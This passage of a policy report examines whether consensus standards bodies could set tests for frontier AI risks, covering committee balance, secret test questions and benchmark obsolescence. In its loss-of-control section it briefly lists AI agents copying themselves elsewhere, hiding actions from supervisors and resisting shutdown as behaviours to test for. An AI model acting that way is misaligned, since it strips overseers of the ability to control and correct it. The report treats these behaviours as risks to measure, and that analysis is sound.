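| Candidate | What it specifies | Evidence on the five attributes | Would it qualify? | What the public record doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | National votes, comments and appeals at ISO | Yes | Balance of interests in the drafting group |
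| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management process | As above, plus adoption as an American National Standard | Yes | As above |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | General testing practice | Eight-week committee ballot with a lower bar than a full standard | Probably | How much weight an agency would give a technical specification |
| IEEE 7000 series; ASTM F3269 | Design processes, transparency levels; limits on aircraft functions | Open ballots, limits on producers, 75 or 90 per cent approval, appeals | Yes | Whether each committee was balanced in practice |
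| ISO/IEC 42119-7 and 42119-8 | Red teaming; testing of text systems | Committees still working on them | Not yet | Final content and date |
| AILuminate | Test method and grades | Outsiders can join the working group | Doubtful | Balance, formal approval and appeals |
| Model Context Protocol; Agent2Agent | Message formats | Open discussion, but maintainers or company representatives decide | No | Whether a consensus body will adopt them |
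| Frontier Model Forum reports | Descriptions of testing practice and thresholds | Membership limited to frontier developers | No | How outside advice changed the texts |
| Laboratories' frameworks | Management process and thresholds in words | One company writes and changes each | No | Little |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Management process | Workshops and comments, but no vote | No | Little |
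| AI 800-1 and AI 800-2 | Misuse management; benchmark practice | Public comment, but no vote, balance rule or appeal | No | Whether a consensus body will adopt them |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | No standard yet | Meetings and requests for comment | No | Which guidelines will follow |

A "yes" means that the process used to develop the standard appears to meet the procedural requirements. An agency would still have to decide whether the standard suited its purpose, and few of these standards would suit a rule about dangerous capabilities.

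### What is missing for frontier risks

Many tests measure AI cyber risk, but apparently no standard for it qualifies. Cybench, published in 2024 by a Stanford-led team, uses 40 tasks from hacking competitions. Under the June order, federal agencies are developing classified benchmarks. No consensus body has voted on Cybench or the classified benchmarks. Consensus documents on AI and cybersecurity tend to cover protecting AI systems from hackers, as AAMI's CR515 does for medical devices, but a well-protected model could still be very good at hacking.

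In biology, a related consensus standard, ISO 20688-2 (2024), covers companies that make synthetic genes and includes screening orders for dangerous sequences. It shows that a consensus body can write a standard that addresses a catastrophic risk. But it applies when somebody orders DNA, after a chatbot might have helped them decide what to order. AILuminate's weapons category and the AI laboratories' own tests come closer to covering that help, but neither is clearly a consensus standard.

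Loss of control is the hardest of the three, partly because people don't agree on what to measure. One test might check whether an agent can copy itself to another computer, another whether it hides its actions from its supervisors, and a third whether it resists being switched off. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how people or other systems take control back. It can help a designer build a working off switch, but it doesn't test whether a capable model would try to get around the switch.

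NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red-team testing, evaluations of agents, or how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. For agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2, academic work and an example protocol from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own. None of these is a consensus standard, though all may be good sources.

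A little-known consensus test for one of these dangers could exist, since standards bodies have hundreds of committees. If an agency searched and found nothing, it could still take its definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, require developers to have a management system that meets 42001, and use 42119-2 to plan the testing. It would need another source for the prompts, grading rules and pass mark.

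## Can standards work led by AI laboratories be open and balanced?

Consensus standards lack prompts, grading rules and pass marks, which exist mostly inside AI laboratories. To write a good chemical-weapons test, a committee needs people who have run such tests, access to the most capable models (preferably before their release and without their safeguards) and records of how earlier models answered. The laboratories have most of this. But their own models would be tested, so each laboratory has a reason to prefer a test that its next model will pass.

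People outside the AI laboratories have some of the expertise a standards committee needs. CAISI tests models itself, university researchers have published benchmarks, and a toxicologist can judge better than most software engineers whether a model's answer would help a poisoner. But without the laboratories' cooperation, a committee couldn't try out a draft test on an unreleased model.

OMB's criteria allow companies to help write the standards that will apply to them. An agency would have to check whether other people could also take part and whether one interest decided the result.

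### Who sits on the European committee?

Most of the available numbers come from Europe. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in 2021. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked them for standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, the law presumes that companies following the standard comply with the requirements it covers. These standards concern high-risk uses of AI, such as in education or hiring, rather than frontier safety, but JTC 21 still shows who takes part when AI standards carry legal weight.

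CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), researchers at that campaign group, which monitors corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who claimed to be on JTC 21 or whom others described as members. They added a few names from other online sources, such as conference profiles, and found 143 people:

| Group | People | Share |
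|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure, that 55 per cent of the members it identified were corporate, comes from the first two rows. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

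The sample is incomplete. The Commission told the campaigners that more than 200 experts were involved, and *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the number above 300. The campaigners may therefore have found fewer than half of the members. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act, unlike a civil servant, gains from advertising a seat on the committee. That would inflate the corporate share, though the campaigners saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online.

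The European Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part in the standards work. In January 2025, it accepted that industry "still represents the majority of participants" (European Commission, 2025). In February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that it held no official statistics, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

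The two counts may differ because the committee changed or because different people answered. A simpler explanation is that they treat consultants differently. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had called themselves independent, the corporate share would have been 38 per cent instead of 55, with no change in membership. The Commission gave no response rate or detailed figures. These are on an online platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

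### Votes and drafting

Both counts are of individuals, but countries vote on JTC 21's standards through their national standards bodies, so Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the members of national AI committees that publish their membership. More than half of the French committee came from industry and 4 per cent from civil society. Industry also had more than half of the 89 members of the British committee, which still takes part in European standards work, and civil society had two. Industry had 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch committee. These figures are more reliable than the LinkedIn count because they come from published lists, but the campaigners chose the categories and only a few countries publish such lists.

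A list of participants doesn't show who does the work. One official on a national AI committee told the campaigners that about 20 people follow the work closely and at most five write the standards. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points, as if there were consensus, but all had the same line manager. Both accounts are anonymous anecdotes. But the second describes something a head count would miss, because a multinational with offices in seven countries can join seven national committees.

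There seem to be no recent figures on who takes part in standards work at ISO, whose AI standards INCITS normally adopts word for word as American standards. The campaigners cite a 2004 study in which industry and consultants made up half of the participants and campaign groups 3 per cent, but it is too old to be much of a guide to AI work. They also found editors' names for seven ISO and IEC standards that the European committee was drawing on, and six of the editors worked for companies.

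Editors matter because they control the draft. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told the campaigners that companies with an internal policy submit it as a contribution and so frame the discussion for everyone else. An AI laboratory with a finished testing protocol would have the same advantage over a toxicologist with only a list of concerns.

Fees are a small part of the problem. A multinational will hardly notice a national body's membership fee, but a small group also has to pay for travel and find someone with the time. One nonprofit participant said it took nine months just to get access to the documents. Only 14 of the EU's 27 member states answered the survey behind the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), and 8 of those had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics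 take part.

### Getting into the American groups

Nobody appears to have published a similar count for the American committee on AI standards. INCITS's rules require the committee's voting members to pay a fee and attend meetings. Two other groups could shape frontier-safety standards before any committee votes on them, and each has its own conditions for joining.

The NIST AI Consortium, the larger of the two, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. These include state and local governments, nonprofits, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*. NIST renamed the consortium, changed its scope and invited new members in May 2026 (NIST, 2026). Any organisation can apply if it can contribute expertise, products, data or models.

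An applicant sends a letter describing what it would contribute. NIST (2026) selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis and reviews new ones about twice a year. A successful applicant signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. According to NIST's FAQ, the agreement must name every participant. A toxicologist would therefore normally need a university or other organisation to join on her behalf.

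These terms are fairly open, since a campaign group with relevant expertise can apply on the same basis as a software company. But they do nothing to ensure balance, because members are accepted first come, first served, regardless of how many already come from industry. The total of 280 members also doesn't show how many sell AI.

The Consortium doesn't approve standards, so it doesn't need all five attributes. But according to ExecutiveGov, one of its six task groups will help write NIST's "zero drafts" on AI testing. Another, which NIST has restarted, will share methods for measuring chemical and biological risks. Members of these groups could influence the choice of prompts before the public sees anything. If a standards body used their work, an agency would want to know who the members were.

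The Frontier Model Forum has much stricter membership rules. Under the terms it announced in July 2023, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. These rules are reasonable for a trade body whose members want to exchange information, but a Forum draft would reach a standards committee with only the laboratories' views in it.

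### A balance example

Suppose a consensus body for the chemical-weapons test has 24 members, half of them from AI laboratories. ANSI normally limits any interest category to a third of the seats on a body handling a safety-related standard, so this body would be over the limit.

The body could recruit 12 more outsiders, giving the laboratories 12 of 36 seats, or cut the laboratories to 6 of 18 seats. It might instead split the laboratories into two categories of 6, perhaps "closed-model developers" and "open-model developers", each with a quarter of the seats. That would meet the limit on paper, but the laboratories would still hold half the seats.

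The table shows what each change does if a standard needs two-thirds of the votes and every member votes.

| Body | Laboratory seats | Other seats | Approvals needed | Outside votes the laboratories need to pass a text | Can outsiders pass a text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 12 | 16 | 4 | No |
| 12 outsiders added | 12 | 24 | 24 | 12 | Yes |
| Laboratories cut to 6 seats | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | Yes |
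| Laboratories split into two categories | 6 + 6 | 12 | 16 | 4 | No |

In the original body, the laboratories can block any text they dislike and need to persuade only a third of the outsiders to pass one they like. After either real change, they need half of the outsiders and can no longer block a text that all the outsiders support. The split into two categories leaves the laboratories with the same power they had in the original body. ANSI forbids adding categories to get around the limit, but the two names sound plausible, so enforcing the rule would depend on someone noticing that both groups want an easy test.

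Recruiting more outsiders works only if they vote. If just 12 of the 24 outsiders return their ballots, the total falls to 24 votes and the laboratories again need only 4 from outside. The stories from Europe suggest this is a realistic worry, since volunteers with other jobs are the most likely to miss a ballot.

Hidden funding could do more damage. If 4 of the original 12 outsiders were consultants whom the laboratories paid, the laboratories would control 16 of 24 votes, exactly enough to pass anything. (Packing a committee's vote can also break antitrust law.)

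AI laboratories might never reach the voting limit on a frontier-safety committee. The June 2026 House draft would probably have covered five companies, and with one vote each they would hold 21 per cent of the votes on a 24-member committee. They could still supply the first draft of the standard, the test results and most of the people who understand those results. An agency that checked only the seats would miss this, so it should also ask who wrote the text and whether anyone else could test the laboratories' claims.

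### When the test has to stay secret

Openness also conflicts with confidentiality, which standards bodies and testers want for different reasons.

CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents internal. When participants use information that is not in the official minutes, the code of conduct also bars them from revealing who else took part, or whom those people work for, without consent. The platform where members share documents shows which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. The Commission defends this confidentiality partly by arguing that disclosing preparatory material for draft standards would harm the two bodies' business.

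This kind of secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a committee is balanced, and it does not protect the public from a dangerous document. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho wrote that access to agendas, minutes and the committee's composition still raised important issues. She asked the Commission to discuss whether it could legally require more transparency. A US agency that received a standard from such a committee would struggle to tell whether one interest had dominated it.

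Secrecy about the test itself is easier to justify. If the questions were published, developers could train their models on them. Someone might also learn from the questions which steps matter in making a nerve agent, and certainly could from the answer key. But OMB's definition of due process includes access to other participants' views and objections, and an objection to a test question means little to participants who can't read the question.

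The committee could publish the method and keep the test questions private. It would vote on what the questions must cover, their difficulty and number, and who grades the answers. AILuminate already works much like this. This arrangement fits the Circular best because everyone can comment on the part the committee approves.

A fair method can still produce bad questions. Suppose an independent testing body holds a pool of 1,000 questions, 50 of them flawed. A reviewer who saw 50 questions chosen at random would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed question, so the public could get some assurance even if very few people saw any of the questions. But if only 5 questions were flawed, the chance would drop to about 23 per cent, and even one wrong answer key could matter if the pass mark was close to zero.

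The laboratories might also learn the secret test questions. If a tester sends the questions to a model running on the developer's own computers, the developer can record them. The testing body would need either fresh questions each time or an agreement to run the model where the developer can't see the prompts. Otherwise, the company being tested could see questions that are withheld from outside experts such as toxicologists.

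Under tiered access, the public might read the method, the consensus body might also see summary results, and a small vetted panel might read the questions. NIST's consortium has a version of this. According to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, NIST alone will decide who joins any separate national-security research group, and extra security requirements will apply.

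Whether tiered access satisfies the Circular depends on who gets into the top tier. Vetting could be "non-discriminatory" if the same security rules applied to everyone and the panel included toxicologists and independent testers as well as laboratory staff. A panel chosen entirely at an official's discretion would be harder to defend as part of a consensus process. The panel could report objections without the dangerous details. For example, it could record that it corrected the answer key to one question, and by what vote. Members of the consensus body could then judge whether the panel took objections seriously, though they would have to trust its judgment on the chemistry.

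Classified benchmarks, such as those the June executive order requires for cyber abilities, protect dangerous content best, but they can't go through an open vote. An agency that used one could still ask a consensus body to write the unclassified parts, such as the rules for how many attempts to make and how to report uncertainty. Outsiders are best able to check the arithmetic in those parts.

For chemical weapons, the best of these arrangements seems to be a public method with private questions that a mixed panel inspects. This keeps value judgments, such as how much help counts as dangerous, in the public method, where everyone can debate them.

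### Do the laboratories need to lead?

The practical argument for industry leadership is that companies have the necessary skills. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people and industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the specifications. When JTC 21 fell behind, Commission officials mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

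Leadership by the laboratories might also make companies more willing to comply. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) makes the related point that companies have less reason to fight voluntary rules they helped write. It also warns that voluntary rules have little force when companies depart from them.

The case against lab-led standards is that many of the choices aren't technical. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that if industry supplies the technical standards, private companies decide how to weigh innovation against people's safety, and voters can't remove them. They call this a "democratic deficit". Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so the objection also comes from within the industry. He and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, propose that governments set the required outcomes and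 license private regulators to enforce them, an approach close to the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act.

A technical definition can carry a value judgement, as the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 shows. The standard treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and people's rights. An expert who worked on both the ISO and the European committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody had challenged ISO's definition until the European committee took it up. The expert thought the definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. American companies had pushed for the European committee to use 42001 for quality management, according to the expert, and a Microsoft employee had edited the standard.

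That episode supports both sides. The narrow group accepted a definition that a broader group found unsuitable for protecting the public, as critics of capture would predict. But the companies did not prevail. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, and the European committee wrote a separate standard. ETUC reported in November 2025 that a working group had unanimously agreed on the text of that standard on 14 October.

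In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) call for many more academics and civil society groups to take part, but argue that standards come out of conflict and compromise and don't inevitably serve a single cause. Companies disagree with each other too. A laboratory that already runs 3,000 attempts at the chemical-weapons test might want a strict standard because complying would cost its competitors more.

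Much of the evidence of capture comes from a campaign group and its anonymous sources, and nobody has compared similar standards from balanced and unbalanced committees to see whether the unbalanced committees write weaker ones. The evidence that laboratories must lead is no better, because it shows only that committees need their expertise. Laboratories could supply that expertise as members, witnesses or sources of data without writing the draft or choosing the pass mark.

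A sensible division would let laboratory staff do much of the measurement work, such as deciding how to run a model or detect a grading error, and leave decisions about acceptable risk to the agency or a body the laboratories can't control.

### Remedies with a track record

EU law gives small firms, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation in European standards work. One organisation for each receives public money. Together they get an average of about €4.2 million a year for all subjects, not just AI. The four organisations have no votes, but the one for small firms runs the working group on risk and quality management, which reached the unanimous agreement, and the one for consumers has experts in every working group.

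The results are uneven. The environmental group mostly watches the AI work, and the Commission's own evaluation found that long processes, participation costs and inexperience still hold these organisations back. To gain more say in the votes, the consumer group used money from a private foundation to set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries and prepare them for their national committees, ETUC reported in June 2025.

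Circular A-119 already allows US agencies to fund standards work, including through grants. An agency could pay for a toxicologist's time and travel, and she could have a vote on a consensus body under ANSI's rules. The money would have to reach people with the right skills, because a consumer advocate who can't tell whether a chemistry answer is usable will have trouble resisting a laboratory's draft.

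The Commission has seven officials registered as observers on JTC 21. They don't vote or draft, but they comment during the work, and the Commission decides at the end whether to accept each standard. In February 2025 it reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Later that year it sent the cybersecurity draft back for improvements, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite.

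A government's power to refuse a standard probably matters more than its officials' presence at committee meetings. US agencies have this power because they can find a standard impractical or adopt only part of it. US officials can also vote and chair committees, and NIST can write the first draft, so a company with a finished protocol loses the advantage of supplying it. A government draft helps less if laboratories supply most of its material. Federal agencies aren't neutral either, because they want AI to succeed for economic and military reasons.

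The EU appointed independent chairs, mostly academics, to run the drafting of its code of practice on general-purpose AI. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but the companies that make the models got their own workshops with the chairs, which other participants couldn't attend. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later concluded that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*.

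Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, so the code wasn't simply what the companies wanted. The chairs seem to have kept control of the text but given some participants more access to them than others. A standards body could do better by having its chair publish a record of every meeting with a laboratory. It would still need a vote, because drafting by independent chairs, however fair, is a consultation.

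Corporate Europe Observatory asked that European consultants name the clients they represent on AI standards. The Commission replied that the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, would shut out the AI companies whose expertise the standards committee needs. That is a good reason to let people with conflicts take part, but it doesn't justify letting them keep those conflicts undisclosed. An engineer from an AI laboratory could state her employer and still take part and vote.

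ANSI's rules already require members to disclose funding that might affect their interest category. This is the easiest of the remedies, and it would expose the four paid consultants in the example if they answered honestly. An agency still wouldn't know how much the money had influenced them. In a small field, many of the best outside experts will have worked for a laboratory or received a grant or free access to its models, and a body that excluded all of them might have nobody left who could challenge the draft.

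JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness, which trade unions and small firms started in 2023, publishes newsletters and ran a questionnaire on members' interests. In *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024), CEN-CENELEC also promised indicators to help working groups track their progress. But when the committee fell behind, the CEN-CENELEC technical board told it to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts" for the six most delayed standards. The board also allowed publication without a final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. Some committee experts objected, and the chair wrote a plan to address their concerns.

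Choosing people who are already active favours organisations that can afford full-time staff, whatever the indicators show. An American standards body under the same time pressure could limit this effect by reserving places in each drafting group for outsiders who are funded to take part, publishing who paid each member, and keeping the final ballot of the whole consensus body.

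## Can AI standards reach consensus before they go out of date?

Giving outsiders a real say in a standard takes time, because volunteers have to read drafts, write objections and wait for answers. If a test goes out of date while the committee is still discussing it, the standard will be useless even if the process was fair.

### How long does it take to write a standard?

Comparable averages for different kinds of standards body are scarce, but the histories of a few AI documents give a rough idea:

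| Document | Body | Work began | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 (vocabulary) | ISO and IEC | 2018 | 2022 | About 4 years |
| IEEE 7000 (ethics in system design) | IEEE, which ANSI accredits | 2016 | 2021 | About 5 years |
| IEEE 7003 (bias) | IEEE | 2017 | 2024 | About 7 years |
| AILuminate 1.0 (chatbot safety test) | MLCommons, a consortium | October 2023 | December 2024 | About 14 months |

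Four documents are too few to prove much, but the consortium was by far the fastest and had the least formal process. The two IEEE standards cover ethics and bias, which people were always likely to argue about. The vocabulary should have been easier to agree on, but it still took four years.

ANSI's required waiting periods are too short to explain why IEEE took so long. They total about two and a half months, with 30 days after a project notice and usually 45 days for public comment. The rules let a committee spend years on the text between those two periods.

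ISO plans its projects on tracks of 18, 24 or 36 months. An ISO planning chart counts this time from when countries approve the proposal, so it excludes any preliminary study and the vote on whether to begin, which normally takes 12 weeks. The 36-month track allows about two years to prepare a draft for the main national vote, and the 24-month track allows about one. Both then leave about a year for translation, voting, replies to comments and publication.

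Comment and voting periods normally take up about a sixth of a 36-month project. Under the procedural rules in ISO/IEC (2026), countries normally get 8 weeks to comment on a committee draft, 12 weeks for the main vote and 6 weeks for a final vote, or 26 weeks in total. Much of the remaining time goes to writing the text and answering comments. The committee has to respond to every comment, and its secretariat may take 16 weeks after the main vote to prepare the final text.

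ISO automatically cancels a project that hasn't reached the final approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to 12 months. Time that laboratories spend checking whether a draft method gives them all the same results doesn't count towards the limit. A standard for a chemical-weapons test would need that kind of check, so it could take longer than the limit to develop.

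Schedules for standards can slip even on routine subjects. In November 2023, a committee began revising ISO 7372, a directory of the data items used in trade documents, on the 24-month track. The project leader thought that was too short, and the committee moved to 36 months, according to ISO/TC 154's *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024).

A project can go much faster if it starts with a finished text. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards institute, gives nine months as ISO's shortest path, in which the proposal goes straight to the main national vote. The drafters have then already done the slow work outside ISO, under rules they chose themselves.

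### The late European standards

The EU's AI Act shows what can happen when legal duties depend on standards that nobody has written yet. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national officials, gives the official timetable. Euronews (2025) reported a different planned date, August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

| Step | Original date | Later date |
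|---|---|---|
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standards the Commission requested in May 2023 | April 2025 | August 2026, under a new request |
| Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties begin for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a finished standard brings the legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission announced the reference to EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That was 41 months after the request and 11 weeks after the duties were originally due to begin.

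By then, the EU had moved the dates back under a deal that negotiators reached on 7 May 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) explains that the full set of standards wasn't expected until late 2026 and that several countries were also late in choosing the authorities and testing bodies that would enforce the law, so the standards were only part of the reason. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the eight categories of stand-alone high-risk systems kept the same obligations, such as risk management and human oversight.

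*Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, by Adam Leon Smith, describes the committee's hundreds of experts from 35 countries and their heated debates over working methods and who could take part. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, doesn't attribute the committee's difficulties to its size alone, and wrote elsewhere that the Commission had asked for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". According to the Council's presentation, many of the experts had never drafted a standard before.

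Inclusiveness therefore probably did slow the work, but European standards ran late long before AI. Smith points out that the revision of a cement standard had dragged on for more than a decade. Nearly all manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until a cybersecurity standard arrived in 2025, because before then they had no standard they could declare they met.

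In autumn 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC tried to make up time. ETUC reported that on 30 September they stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the public enquiry on the requested standards ended. Two weeks later they approved the small drafting group and the option of skipping the final vote.

The most serious drawback of the measures is how they would treat comments. If a draft does well enough in the public enquiry to skip the final vote, the committee will deal with the comments "in the next version", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A mistake found during the enquiry could therefore still be published, in a standard that gives companies a legal advantage. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that the measures could undermine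 consensus.

An American standards body would have trouble copying this shortcut, because both Circular A-119 and ANSI expect it to consider objections before it approves the text. Skipping the final vote might not save much time either. In ISO's planning chart, the last stage takes about five months with the vote and about four without it.

Stand-alone high-risk systems got 16 extra months without the new duties, and some of the companies that sell them have employees on the committee. None of these accounts suggests that anyone stalled on purpose. But a US law that made duties wait for a consensus standard would give companies a reason to prolong the committee's debates.

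### How long do AI tests last?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated about 14 months after its launch, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

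Epoch AI released *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A standard that had adopted the original problems would have kept those errors in place. Supporters of a slow process could answer that a proper review might have caught them before publication.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, failed in another way. OpenAI released the 500-problem set in August 2024 and gave up on it 18 months later, in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.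 OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

These are two famous benchmarks that became outdated, so they may exaggerate how quickly tests age in general. They also measure skills that companies want their models to have. A test of whether a chatbot refuses to help with chemical weapons would age differently. Developers would not try to saturate it in the same sense, but they could train their models, on purpose or by accident, to refuse its exact questions, and then every model would pass, including dangerous ones.

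Saturation might matter less for a test of dangerous knowledge. If every new model answers all the questions correctly, the test can no longer show which model knows the most, but it still shows that all of them are above the limit. An agency that only wanted to know whether extra safeguards were necessary could keep using it for a while.

Some parts of a test hardly go out of date. For example, the arithmetic behind the 2,995 attempts will not change.

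### A benchmark goes through the system

Suppose a research group publishes a chemical-weapons benchmark in January 2027, and a standards body starts work on it the same day. Assume that:

- drafting takes two years
- the agency needs six months to propose a rule, and another year to consider comments and bring the final rule into force
- the benchmark stays useful for 14 months, like FrontierMath Tier 4

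The figures for the agency are guesses, and probably optimistic ones for a rule that large companies would fight.

| Date | Event | Age of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Research group publishes the benchmark | 0 months |
| March 2028 | Benchmark stops being useful | 14 months |
| January 2029 | Standards body publishes the standard | 24 months |
| July 2029 | Agency proposes the rule | 30 months |
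| July 2030 | Rule takes effect | 42 months |

The benchmark would have been useless for ten months by the time the standard came out, and for 28 months by the time the rule took effect. Because incorporation by reference fixes the edition, developers would keep running the benchmark until the agency amended the rule. OMB suggests a review three to five years after the rule takes effect, when the benchmark would be six and a half to eight and a half years old.

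Speeding up only one half of the process wouldn't be enough. The next table uses 2 months for an agency that recognises tests, as FDA does, instead of writing them into a rule, and 6 months for the fastest realistic route through a standards body.

| Drafting | Agency's step | Benchmark's age when it counts | Useful life left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18-month rule | 42 months | None, 28 months late |
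| 24 months | 2-month recognition | 26 months | None, 12 months late |
| 6 months | 18-month rule | 24 months | None, 10 months late |
| 6 months | 2-month recognition | 8 months | 6 months |

An agency could save some time by writing its proposal while the committee was still drafting, but it would risk asking the public to comment on a text that later changed. Even in the table's best case, developers would get only half a year of useful testing before the work had to start again.

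ISO/IEC rules require committees to cancel or convert a project if it will probably finish so late that the market settles on something else. For AI tests, the market will often have done so before the committee writes its first draft.

### Starting from a better draft

Since drafting takes most of the time, NIST began writing "zero drafts" in March 2025 to give standards committees a better first draft. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, writes a draft, revises it after comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, people can comment on the choice of topic, the outline and the draft. NIST has taken up two of the four topics it originally offered.

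The first full draft, on how developers should document their models and datasets for the public, came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 16 September. NIST planned to submit a final version to a standards body after further rounds of comment, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). So the formal process hadn't started 18 months after the project began. The total would be at least 27 months if the draft then took ISO's nine-month track, or at least 42 on the 24-month track.

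The pilot has not been fast, although pilots always have early problems and NIST was also trying to include people who don't normally write standards. Anyone can email comments to NIST without joining a committee. NIST puts these comments on the public record, which it did not plan to do for comments on its draft guidance on benchmarks. Commenters can't vote or appeal unless they later join the standards body, and by then NIST has already settled much of the structure.

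For frontier safety, the choice of topics for standards is a bigger limitation than the speed of developing them. The planned general framework for testing may stay current for years, but only because it contains so little detail about particular tests.

An ISO or IEC committee can also adopt a document that another organisation has already published. It can do this through a Publicly Available Specification, a format for urgent needs. The committee's chair can start the vote, which lasts eight weeks. A laboratory's testing protocol or the AILuminate benchmark could in theory be adopted this way within about half a year.

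Technical Specifications and Publicly Available Specifications are faster to publish, but they need fewer votes and give countries less chance to make changes. If 30 countries vote, all of them full members of the committee, a full International Standard needs 23 in favour, a Technical Specification needs 20 and a Publicly Available Specification needs only 16. A vote of 16 to 14 would hardly be the "general agreement" that Circular A-119 requires, though a vote of 28 to 2 might be. Neither type of specification has a compulsory committee stage at which countries can comment before the vote. Any change that isn't editorial requires another vote, so a committee in a hurry will be tempted to leave a flawed question uncorrected.

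The rules also allow competing specifications on the same subject. Two laboratories could each get their own protocol published, and an agency would again have to choose between them. A Publicly Available Specification must become another kind of document or be withdrawn within six years. Though short for a standard on something like pipe fittings, that limit is very long for an AI benchmark.

ASTM's provisional standards are similar. ASTM reserves them for emergencies and urgent regulatory needs. They last at most two years and need approval only from a subcommittee, so ASTM doesn't consider them full consensus standards. An agency could still use one, but would have a weak case for giving it the federal preference for voluntary consensus standards.

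Adoption by a standards body doesn't keep a document current. SPDX, a format for listing software components, became an ISO/IEC standard in 2021, based on version 2.2.1. When the project released version 3.0 in April 2024, the ISO/IEC standard was still based on 2.2.1.

### Keeping a standard current

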